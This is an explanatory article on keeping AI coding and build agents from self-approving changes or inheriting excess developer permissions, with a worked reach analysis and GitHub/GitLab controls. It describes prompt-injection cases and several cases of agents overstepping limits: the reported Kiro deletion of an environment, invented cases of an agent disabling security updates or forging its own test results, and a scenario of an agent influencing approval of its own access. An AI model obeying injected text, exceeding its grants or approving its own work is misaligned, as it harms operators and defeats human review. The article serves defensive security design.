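# Build Agents That Approve Their Own Changes, and Permissions Inherited from Compromised Developer Devices

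## How code reaches production, and where agents gain power

Software companies rarely let a programmer change a live product directly. A change starts on the programmer's computer, goes into a shared store of code (the repository), waits for a colleague's review and passes automated tests before it reaches the servers that customers use. Each step requires a person or program with permission to carry it out. AI agents now work at several of these steps. GitHub, a service for hosting code, offers one agent that runs commands on a developer's device, another that writes changes on a remote machine and proposes them, and a third that reviews proposed changes.

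Agents become a risk when their combined permissions exceed what anyone meant to grant. An agent may be able to write, approve and release a change with nobody else involved. Or it may run in a developer's account with all of the developer's access, so anyone who takes over the device or the agent gets that access too.

The term "build agent" has two senses. Microsoft's *Azure Pipelines agents*, the documentation for a service that builds and deploys software, uses "agent" to mean a machine that runs build and deployment jobs one at a time. GitHub calls such a machine a runner, which avoids the ambiguity. Here, a build agent is the software that changes, builds or releases code under some identity, whether an AI model or a fixed script drives it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands. A team that has locked down its runners therefore still has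 to decide what the software acting through them may do.

### Identity and permission

Before a system carries out a request, authentication establishes who is making it, and authorization determines what that requester may do. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the entity that receives authorizations a principal and describes it as "the unit of accountability" in a computer system. A principal can be a person, a program or an AI agent.

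Programs often authenticate with a token, a string of characters that generally works for whoever presents it. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it gives access to, such as reading one repository or writing to every repository a company owns. A service that accepts a valid token usually can't distinguish the rightful holder from a thief. It also can't determine whether the request relates to the job the token was issued for.

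Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but they added that it also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also described separation of privilege, a principle they traced to R. Needham in 1973. If a lock needs two keys held by different people, as a bank safe-deposit box does, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Separation of duties applies the same idea to work by requiring more than one principal to complete a sensitive action. In software delivery, the sensitive action is putting code into production, and the second key is normally a reviewer's approval.

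The 1975 wording does not specify how long "the job" lasts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) read it narrowly in a report on managing the risks of AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on safety research. They say an agent's permissions should fit its current task and change as the task changes, and that any increase should need explicit authorization. On that reading, even a modest permission granted at deployment breaks the rule if the agent keeps it for a later task that does not need it.

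### From the device to production

The table gives a common arrangement for a team that hosts its code on a service like GitHub.

| Step | Principal that acts | Credential it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change on a device | The developer, or a coding agent in the developer's account | The developer's login session, plus any keys and tokens stored on the device |
| Sending it to the repository and opening a pull request | The developer, or a remote coding agent with its own identity | The developer's key or access token, or the remote agent's restricted credential |
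| Review | A second person | That person's account on the hosting service |
| Pipeline (automated building and testing) | A job on a runner | A token issued for the job, plus any stored secrets the job can read |
| Deployment | A pipeline job | A stored cloud key, or a short-lived token from the cloud provider |

The setup in the first row is the loosest. A developer's device tends to accumulate credentials for the repository, the cloud and whatever else the developer has worked on, and a coding agent started from the command line runs with that developer's permissions. GitHub makes its command-line agent ask before each action, so the developer can refuse a bad command, but this doesn't reduce what the account can do.

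Developers push a change to a branch, a separate version of the code where edits don't affect the main version, and then open a pull request, which proposes merging the branch. A remote agent can do the same under its own name. GitHub's remote agent, Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch. Its commits (saved sets of changes) list the agent as author and the person who requested the work as co-author. Its pull requests stay in draft until a human takes them further, and the agent cannot approve or merge them.

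Review is useful only if the reviewer is independent of the author, and agents make it less clear who the author is. If a developer asks an agent for a change, the agent is listed as the author. A simple rule against approving one's own work would therefore let the developer approve it, giving one person control of both the change and its approval. GitHub prevents this by barring the person who asked for the pull request from approving it. When an automation starts the agent on a schedule or after an event, GitHub bars the person who created the automation.

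The steps in the pipeline don't always happen in the table's order. Teams commonly run tests on a pull request before anyone approves it, because reviewers want to see the results. Testing a change means running it, so code that nobody has read may run on a machine that holds a credential. On GitHub, that credential is a token that GitHub creates for each job and limits to one repository. It expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners and 24 hours on runners that a company operates itself. The job may also be able to read pipeline secrets, which are passwords and keys that a team stores for its pipeline, often to access systems outside the repository.

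The harm a compromised job can do depends on where the change came from. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that a pull request from a fork, an outsider's separate copy of the repository, normally runs with read-only permission and no secrets. A pull request from a branch inside the repository lacks that protection, so an attacker who can run commands on the runner may try to steal secrets or use the job token's write permission. Copilot cloud agent's branches are inside the repository, which helps explain why GitHub by default treats the agent like an outside contributor and holds its pipeline runs until a person with write access approves them.

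Repository administrators can now turn off that default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), a March notice that uses an earlier name for the agent, introduced a setting that gets test results sooner by removing the wait for approval. GitHub warns in the setting's instructions that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The agent still can't merge anything, but its code can act with real permissions before a human has looked at it, which a team will miss if it treats only the merge as dangerous.

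The risk also depends on who runs the machine. Microsoft gives each job on its hosted machines a fresh virtual machine and discards it afterwards, but caches and configuration persist between jobs on a machine the customer runs. A harmful job on a customer's machine may therefore leave something behind that affects a later job, perhaps one with better credentials.

At deployment, the pipeline authenticates to the cloud provider. It can use a stored key that stays valid between releases, or OpenID Connect, a standard that GitHub describes as letting a job get a short-lived token directly from the provider. Whoever wrote the change may have no production credential, but anyone who controls what the pipeline executes can make it use the deployment credential on their behalf. A list of an agent's own permissions therefore understates its reach, meaning everything it can cause.

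### What AI agents change

Pipelines used scripts long before they used language models, and some of those scripts held powerful credentials. But a script's author fixes its actions in advance, so a reviewer can read the script and work out which permissions it will use. This is harder with an agent, because it chooses its actions after reading its inputs.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows the difference with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits. Conventional software would have stopped because a renewal falls outside its rules, and an employee would have seen a new legal commitment and asked someone. A spare permission on a script's token mostly goes unused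 unless someone alters or subverts the script, whereas an agent might use one in the course of ordinary work.

The model only produces output such as text. A harness, the software around the model, gives it tools and context and turns its output into file edits, commands and calls to other services. OpenAI cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. When a harness on a laptop calls a model in a data centre, the commands run on the laptop, where they can access its files and credentials.

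Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form, so text in a file, a web page or a bug report can act as an instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. OpenAI considers instructing the model a weak defence against this. It relies on repository rules that block the unsafe change, and on letting the agent propose a fix but not merge it.

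The underlying weakness predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

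Hardy looked for the bug but found no faulty line. Blocking file names in other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and a check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until someone added the licence. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

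A coding agent that reads a stranger's bug report is in much the same position as that compiler. It has its account's permissions and takes in text from people who lack them. If anything, the agent is easier to misuse, because the Tymshare user could choose only a file's name, while injected text may change which action the agent attempts.

### Two paths and three causes

The first way agents gain too much power is delegation, in which one principal lets another act with some of its authority. A team lets an agent write code. Reviews pile up, so the team lets the agent approve routine changes or call a second agent that approves them. Later, someone sets the pipeline to deploy any approved change. Each grant looks sensible at the time, but together they let the agent take its own change to production. This is self-approval, and it requires no stolen password or broken rule, so every log entry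 shows a valid authorization.

The second path runs through the developer's device. An agent in a developer's session inherits all of the developer's permissions, whether or not its task requires them. Bengio and colleagues cite security advice from Huawei Cloud on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which warns that the agent runs with the user's permissions directly on the host machine and that an attacker who compromises it gains full control of that machine. The credentials on the device then determine how far the damage can spread. A standing credential, which stays valid for weeks or longer, is as useful to the intruder as a token issued that morning, even if the developer has forgotten about it. If the developer is allowed to approve changes that an agent on the same device proposes under another identity, the intruder controls both author and approver, which again amounts to self-approval.

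Attackers can trigger either path, but so can other things. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a straightforward attack in which someone steals an agent's keys or tokens. This is easier when an organisation never changes them, shares them between agents or protects them poorly.

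In the second case, someone misleads the agent into using its own valid permissions, without stealing anything. The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group with authority over such systems.

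In the third case, which involves no adversary, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they cause reboots. These scenarios are all invented, so they illustrate how the failures work but are not evidence of how common the failures are.

The log may not show the cause, since actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in each case. But each cause needs a different remedy. Revoking a stolen token shuts out the thief who relied on it, but an agent that was misled by hostile text will read the same text again with its new token. Filtering hostile text does not stop an agent from making mistakes on its own. Narrower credentials and an independent approver limit the damage in all three cases, because neither control depends on knowing why the agent acted.

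## Tracing everything an agent can cause

### How vague delegation arises

A build agent's job might be described as "maintain the build", which doesn't specify the actions it can take. The agent might need to change a build script, rerun a failed test or update a software package, and each of these requires a different permission. Teams have an incentive to grant every permission the job might conceivably need, because somebody notices when a missing permission stops the agent, while an agent with too many permissions still works.

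The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies includes an invented case of this kind. An organisation puts an agent in charge of approving purchases and corresponding with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions through it, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Anyone reviewing the tool alone would have rated it low-risk.

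The agencies discuss this under the heading of privilege compromise and scope creep. They define privilege compromise as an agent gaining more access than its function needs through misconfiguration, overly broad grants or a role it inherits by accident. Two of their examples involve no attacker. In one, a calendar bot can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. In the other, an email assistant can write to any inbox. Excess access can spread when agents trust one another, because a compromise of one then affects the others.

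Checking permissions only once is unsafe even if the original grant was correct. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on old authorization decisions after an attacker has taken over one of its components, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request.

Shared service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, make the problem worse. If five agents share an account, it needs every permission that any of them needs, so each agent has all of those permissions. The log may show only the account's name, so investigators can't tell which agent acted. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys.

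Agents can also create other agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can define sub-agents that take on parts of a task. A definition can list the tools a sub-agent may use or the ones it may not. If it does neither, the sub-agent inherits every tool available to sub-agents. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, but most have a restricted set of tools. A sub-agent that a developer defines without restricting its tools may therefore have more tools than a built-in one.

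*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) proposes that a sub-agent should have access only to the resources its role allows. The paper's demonstration attacks showed that a standard installation of OpenClaw does not enforce this limit. The attacks also worked with models from five more vendors, so Cai, Zhang and Hei blame the framework rather than any particular model.

Information about the original request can also disappear as work passes from one agent to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a user's request and gives part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a valid credential that identifies the software but not the user, and nothing connects the final action to what the user authorized. If an agent passes on all its rights, a sub-agent that only needs to summarise a document also gets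 permission to change it.

Pipelines without AI have a similar weakness. GitHub grants permissions to a job as a whole, so every step in the job can use all of them. *Granite* (2025) describes a job in which one step lists the files a pull request changed and another posts comments about them. Only the commenting step needs write permission for pull requests, but an attacker who compromises the other step also gets that permission and can use it to approve pull requests.

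### Reach as a closure

An analyst can compute an agent's reach as a closure, a set that grows by a fixed rule until the rule adds nothing more:

1. Start with the agent's direct permissions.
2. Whenever the permissions in the set let the agent make another principal act as it chooses, add that principal's permissions.
3. Repeat the second step until a full pass adds nothing.

The procedure always ends, because a company has a finite number of principals and permissions. The main difficulty is judging whether the agent can make another principal act "as it chooses". An agent that can start a job but not change what the job does can cause only the job's usual result. If it can also change the job's instructions, it can do everything the job has permission to do.

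Some permissions matter only in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that in an ordinary capability graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. Such a graph can't show that an agent needs two capabilities together to get a third. At each pass, the analyst therefore has to consider what the whole set of permissions makes possible, rather than follow arrows from one permission at a time.

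*Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for chains of agents, uses the established rule that an agent at the end of a chain may do only what every link in the chain allows. Properly delegated authority therefore shrinks along the chain, because it cannot exceed the intersection of the links' scopes, while reach is a union and grows. A company can follow the delegation rule at every link and still have an agent with enormous reach. For example, an agent doesn't need delegated production rights if it can edit a file that controls a program that has them.

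### A worked example

Suppose a company has an agent maintain its build. The agent can edit workflow files (the files that list a pipeline's steps) on a branch, approve pull requests and start the release workflow. It has no production rights. The release workflow runs under a cloud role that controls 3 services and can read 12 secrets.

The main branch accepts a change after one approval, and the company's rule doesn't check whether the approver wrote the change. The release job follows the workflow file on the main branch and runs no other file from the repository. A release manager starts the workflow every Thursday unless someone has started it sooner. A second bot approves any pull request labeled "routine", and the agent can add labels.

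The trace goes as follows:

1. The agent's direct permissions are editing workflow files, approving pull requests, starting the release workflow and adding labels.
2. By editing a workflow file and approving its own pull request, the agent can put altered instructions on the main branch.
3. The release job carries out those instructions, so the agent can make it do anything its role allows. The set now includes control of the 3 services and access to the 12 secrets.
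4. One of the secrets is the key to an account that stores backups. Anyone with the key can act as that account, so the set gains permission to read and delete the backups.
5. Another pass adds nothing.

A reviewer who looked only at the agent's permissions would have found no production access. One who also read the release role's definition would still have missed the backups.

The next step is to remove one permission at a time and run the trace again.

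| Permission removed from the agent | Can the agent still control production? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Editing workflow files | Not on its own | The release job follows only instructions that other people wrote |
| Approving pull requests | Yes | The agent labels its pull request "routine" and the second bot approves it |
| Starting the release workflow | Yes, by Thursday | The release manager starts the job, which then follows the altered file |

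Removing only the agent's approval permission would leave the route through the second bot open. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains that a second component adds no separation if the first party can change its rule, supply all the inputs it accepts, disable it or go around it. Here the bot accepts a label that the agent supplies. To close the approval route, the company would have to remove the agent's approval permission and also stop counting the bot's approvals on the agent's changes.

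Wu and colleagues work for a security company, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but their method is still useful here. They look for the smallest groups of parties that can together make an action happen. At the start of the example, the agent can do this alone. After it loses the right to edit workflow files, it needs a partner who can propose a change to one. The agent can still approve that partner's pull request and start the release. The partner could be an attacker who tricks the agent into approving. Removing the agent's right to edit workflow files therefore stops it from taking its own change to production, but doesn't make its approvals safe.

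The removal also depends on the release job running nothing else that the agent can edit. Many workflows call build scripts stored in the same repository, and an agent that maintains the build would probably have permission to change them. The company would then have to protect every file the job executes. It could also reduce the damage without breaking the path, for instance by giving each service its own release role with only the secrets it needs.

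The second-bot problem has occurred on GitHub. A user could meet the approval requirement for a pull request by having a workflow approve it, without any other person reviewing the change. In January GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets an organisation prevent this, but still allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In May GitHub (2022) extended the setting to also stop workflows from creating pull requests. A company that traces an agent's reach on GitHub should check this setting as well as the agent's own permissions.

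The six agencies' guidance would also prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, or from starting unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The wording leaves it unclear whether a timer and a record could permit an agent to change its own privileges, but the safer reading is that they couldn't. On GitHub, the rule would also have to cover workflow files, because a workflow file can declare the permissions of the job it defines. An agent that can put its own version of such a file on the main branch may be able to raise its privileges without opening a permissions page.

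### Measuring the possible damage

A closure produces a list, and a list of 30 harmless permissions is longer than a list containing one dangerous one. In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the company's controls have taken effect.
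- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

In the worked example, the reachable surface includes the 3 services, the 12 secrets and the backups. If the storage provider refuses to delete any backup for 30 days, the effective blast radius no longer includes losing the backups immediately, although an intruder could still read them. The maximum completed effect is replacing all three services, because the agent's edit can be released without an independent decision. If a person had to approve the release job before it received its role and secrets, the maximum completed effect would be reduced to altering a file on the main branch.

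A control can limit one kind of harm and leave another untouched. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve every message stops the agent from sending one by itself, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them another way. OpenAI therefore recommends testing capabilities together, because some are more dangerous in combination, such as access to sensitive data with a way to send data out, or a command line with unrestricted network access.

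OpenAI gives no scale for any of these measures, so two assessors could rank the same agents differently. The maximum completed effect is probably the easiest to agree on, because the assessor only has to find the next independent decision. The assessor still has to check that the decision is independent, since the second bot's decision in the worked example is not.

### Whether pipelines amplify privilege

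*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) argues that pipelines act as "privilege amplification" mechanisms. An agent may run in a locked-down container, but the workflows it starts may have production credentials, wider network access and permission to deploy. If the agent can also write the scripts those workflows run, it can do things its own container doesn't allow.

The worked example supports this, but a pipeline creates no new permissions, so amplification is limited to the permissions the job has and the agent lacks. A job that only runs tests, with no secrets and read-only access, adds very little. A job with broad permissions that runs fixed steps adds only the effects of those steps.

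Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small experiment on an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had five tools, including one for running pipelines. Goel tested the agent in four scenarios, running each one ten times without protection and ten times with it. In the pipeline scenario, where scripts sent secrets out, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten unprotected runs. With a policy check, it behaved unsafely in none and still completed its task every time. Filtering file content was less effective in a scenario where the files contained injected instructions, reducing the number of unsafe runs from nine to five.

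These results show that the failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in real companies. Goel likewise limits the reported rates to this setup. Even within the setup, zero failures in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The experiment also didn't test a pipeline with only the agent's own permissions, so it doesn't measure how much the pipeline added. The case for amplification is based on how pipelines work, which a company can check by comparing the job's permissions with the agent's.

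### Combinations that a permission review misses

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues more broadly that an agent may pass every least-privilege check and still be dangerous, because it can combine its permissions with those of other agents. The paper proposes an additional standard, least autonomy, which limits what an agent can do together with the agents it can influence. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence directly or through others, which makes it a closure much like reach.

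The model counts an influence link between two agents only if they have some contact and their permissions span a distance in the company's structure above a threshold the company chooses. Agents have contact if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel calculates the distance between two resources as F × 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, counting the whole company as 0, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. For sensitive resources in finance and engineering, which share a parent unit at depth 1, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For two resources in the same finance team, at depth 3, it is about 0.014.

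In one of Parisel's invented cases, an agent comes close to approving its own request. It requests access to a release and writes to a queue of review evidence, which a second agent reads when deciding whether to grant that access. The first agent can therefore influence the decision on its own request. Each agent stays within the example's limit on how widely its powers may spread, so a reviewer checking either one alone would find nothing wrong. The case supports Parisel's claim that checking permissions one by one misses some combinations, but it doesn't show how often such combinations arise, since Parisel reports no results from a real company.

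Parisel's most cautious assumption is that any two agents that can communicate can influence each other. Parisel assumes this even when one agent only gives orders and the other only reports back, because a report can contain instructions. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by Unit 42, a security research group, in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious and hid instructions in its reply, and the assistant bought 10 shares while the user saw only a news summary. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity products, and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the demonstration still shows that a subordinate agent can steer its superior.

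But the assumption can lead to so many flags that the results become hard to use. If one agent directs ten workers, every link is above the threshold and influence runs only downwards, there are 10 pairs in which one agent can influence another. If influence runs both ways, there are 110, because every agent can influence every other through the director. All eleven agents then have the same effective autonomy, so the measure no longer helps a security team decide which to deal with first. Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out message filtering, authentication and the type of message an agent can send. The paper's worked example contains no message links, so it provides no evidence about how many false alarms the assumption would cause.

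The assumption is reasonable for a first pass wherever agents exchange free text, because missing a real route is usually worse than examining a false one. The team can then narrow individual links. If a program restricts a worker's output to "pass" or "fail", the worker can't make the director take arbitrary actions. It can still return a false "pass", so the closure should include whatever the director does after a pass, but not all of the director's permissions.

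The distance threshold can cause the opposite problem by hiding short links. In the worked example, the agent and the second bot work in the same repository. If neither has permissions elsewhere, the distance between them is small, and a threshold meant to catch links between departments would miss the link that lets the bot approve the agent's changes. Parisel's model separately reports a single agent that can authorize its own access, but this route involves two agents. A company that uses the model on a build pipeline should therefore set a very low threshold there or trace approval links regardless of distance.

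### What a delegation record contains

A precise grant makes the closure easier to compute because it lists the agent's direct permissions and their sources. The table replaces "maintain the build" with a record for one invented task.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Update the testing library to version 5 and fix any tests that fail as a result |
| Resources | The dependency list and test folder in the checkout repository |
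| Actions | Read and edit those files on one branch, open a pull request and read test results |
| Expiry | When the pull request closes, or at 6 p.m. the same day if that is sooner |
| Grantor | The named developer who maintains the repository |
| Passing on | Read access only, to sub-agents that cannot pass it on again |

The agent cannot approve pull requests or start a release under this record. If it turns out that the task requires changing a workflow file, the agent has to ask for a new grant. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, requires the new grant to come from an independent authority, since a parent agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have.

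Under the same design, a sub-agent's permissions, scope, budget and expiry may not exceed its parent's. When several sub-agents work at once, their combined budgets may not exceed what the parent has left. A program can enforce these limits only if it can tell when one scope is narrower than another. For example, it needs a rule to determine that reading customer case 123 is narrower than reading all support records.

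"May be passed on" also needs more than a yes or no. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation, including grants that apply only under stated conditions, grants that can be passed on only a fixed number of steps, and grants that need approval from several principals. The record above sets the limit at one step. An agent whose job description names no actions gets roughly full delegation, in which it acts for the grantor without constraints.

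A valid record sets an upper limit on what an agent may do, but circumstances may change before the agent uses the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rechecking authorization at every privileged action, especially after a delay, retry or handover. It also warns that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. The record should therefore identify the parent grant, so that ending the parent's access also ends the access it passed on.

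Revocation can fail for the same reason as the single removals in the worked example. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a formal study of revocable delegation, treats a principal as authorized for a right if any chain of grants connects it to the original source of that right. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain remains valid. That suits an agent with two legitimate employers. But to cut the agent off completely, a security team has to find every chain, which it can do only if the record of each grant names the grantor.

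## Keeping author, approver and deployer separate

The company in the worked example required an approval for every change to its main branch, but its agent could give that approval itself. The rule set no conditions on who could approve a change or what they had to read first.

### Five conditions for a valid approval

An approval is a dependable safeguard only if all of the following are true:

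1. The approver is not the author. If they are the same, one principal can complete the change alone and the approval is just another log entry.
2. Nobody controls both the author and the approver. If someone does, two account names can hide a single decision. A developer might approve code that an agent wrote on the developer's own instructions, or an intruder might operate both accounts from one device.
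3. The approver saw the exact version that will run. If not, the author can win approval for a harmless version and then add to it.
4. The author cannot alter the approval rule or the evidence behind the approval. The rule may depend on files in the repository, such as an ownership file that lists who must review each folder, and the evidence usually includes test results. An author who can edit these can pass a strict review by weakening it.
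5. Deployment accepts only the approved version. If it accepts anything else, whoever can start a deployment can skip the review.

Common control is the hardest of these to check, because a hosting service can distinguish two accounts without having any record of who directs them. Two agents may have different names and still take their instructions from the same file, so anyone who can edit that file controls both. A security team can look for such cases by tracing each principal's reach. If one principal can both write a change and approve it, the two accounts aren't independent. Administrators will usually fail this test because someone has to be able to change the rules, but no build agent should fail it.

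### Two failures at Amazon

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for code editors. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions, held by the service that built the extension. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it. In a related bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that the attacker got the token through a pull request that the build service ran automatically.

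The malicious code reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, AWS at first said the code affected no end users. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, told The Stack that the pull requests behind the theft had not become public, which made it harder for outsiders to check AWS's account.

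The attacker acted with the permissions of a token that belonged to an ordinary build service, and no AI agent misbehaved. A read-only token would have prevented the commit. A branch rule that required someone else's approval would also have prevented it, provided that the token couldn't change or bypass the rule. Even after the commit entered the repository, a release job that accepted only approved code would have kept it out of version 1.84.0.

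Accounts of the other incident conflict. The Financial Times reported that a system AWS customers use was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes.

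Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

Amazon argues that the misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool, or without one. That may be right, and it is a reason to separate duties whether or not a company uses AI. Amazon says it later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that some production access had not required it before. The newspaper's description of Kiro's decision came from unnamed sources, and Amazon didn't confirm it in its reply, so the case is better evidence of a missing approval step than of how AI tools behave.

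### What GitHub and GitLab can enforce

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes rules that an administrator can attach to chosen branches. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* covers similar controls for merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Most of these controls are optional.

| Condition | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| The approver is not the author | Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a rule can require approval from someone other than the last person to push | Two settings bar the creator of a merge request and anyone who added commits to it |
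| Nobody controls both | Whoever asked Copilot for a pull request cannot approve it, and an organisation can stop workflows from approving | A setting makes approvers log in again before they approve |
| The approver saw the exact version | A setting cancels an approval if the proposed change later differs from what the reviewer approved | A setting controls whether approvals survive new commits |
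| The author cannot alter the rule or the evidence | Editing a ruleset takes a special permission, and a rule can accept a test result from one named app only | A setting stops users from editing approval rules within a merge request |

A default that stops authors from approving their own changes may offer little protection if they can override it. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* for version 15.11, an older release, authors could not approve their own merge requests by default. But they could get around this by editing the approval rule in an individual merge request, unless an administrator had locked it. People who had added commits to someone else's merge request could approve it by default.

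#### Approvals that outlast the version

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker can add dangerous code just before a merge if approvals given before the change still count. An agent could do this within seconds of approval.

GitHub offers two defences. The first records the proposed change when a reviewer approves it and cancels the approval if the change later differs, even if the difference comes from another pull request merged in the meantime. The second keeps old approvals but requires one from somebody other than the last person to push. If a branch needs three approvals, two of them may then be for an earlier version. GitHub describes the second option as a compromise for complicated pull requests and considers cancelling old approvals safer for anyone worried about hijacking.

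Reviewers' objections also need protection, because an agent with write permission on GitHub might be able to dismiss an objection to its own work. A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge, but if that reviewer isn't available, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review. In July, GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits dismissal to chosen users, teams and apps.

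#### Rules and evidence that the author can change

A required status check blocks a merge until a test or scan passes. By default, any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check on GitHub, so an agent could mark its own tests as passed. Attackers forged such checks in the wfx-loot campaign. An administrator can prevent this by naming the one app whose result counts. But an agent that can edit the tests can still get that app to report a pass for bad code, so changes to tests also need an independent reviewer.

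Ownership files have a similar weakness. A team can require approval from the owner of any file that a pull request changes, but one approval is enough even if the file has several owners. The ownership file also needs an owner whom the agent cannot impersonate or influence. GitHub also lets administrators use the ruleset to assign up to 15 reviewing teams by file pattern, and authors need special permission to change those assignments. Pattern order matters because a later exemption can cancel an earlier requirement.

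None of this restricts accounts on the ruleset's bypass list, which can include apps. A build agent on that list may be able to merge without approval, so anyone working out what the agent can change should check the list early.

OpenSSF assigns high severity to a configuration that lets workflows approve pull requests. GitHub's setting to block this applies only to workflows, so a team still has to check for bots that approve pull requests through their own accounts.

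#### Deployment

On GitHub, a pipeline job can name a protected environment, such as production, and wait for a reviewer before it proceeds. Up to six users or teams can be listed as reviewers, and one approval is enough. Reviewers could originally approve deployments they had started themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced an option to prevent that.

The option restricts whoever started the deployment, not whoever wrote the code. In the worked example, the release manager starts the release on Thursdays, so if the agent's account were on the reviewer list, the agent could approve the release of its own change. Accounts that write code for a service should therefore stay off the reviewer list for its deployments.

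According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, customers on the Free, Pro and Team plans can use required reviewers only in public repositories. A company on the Team plan can still restrict which branches may deploy from a private repository. If it allows only the protected main branch, the review before the merge must also serve as the deployment approval.

#### Limits on the vendor's own agent

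GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that reviewers can request further changes to Copilot's work in a comment or push commits to its branch themselves. A reviewer who does either becomes a co-author of the change, along with the person who first asked for it, so a careful team would ask someone else for the final approval.

GitHub doesn't let developers approve changes they asked its own agent to make. If a company connects another vendor's agent through an ordinary account, it can't assume that GitHub can identify the developer who instructed the agent. GitHub may then count that developer as an independent reviewer, unless the company adds its own rule.

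### Approving everything the run will read

An approver usually looks at one file or command, but the approved job reads many more files. A workflow file might contain only an instruction to run Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. Those descriptions determine which permissions the new resources get. If somebody edits one of the text files after the approval, a check on the workflow file still passes because that file hasn't changed.

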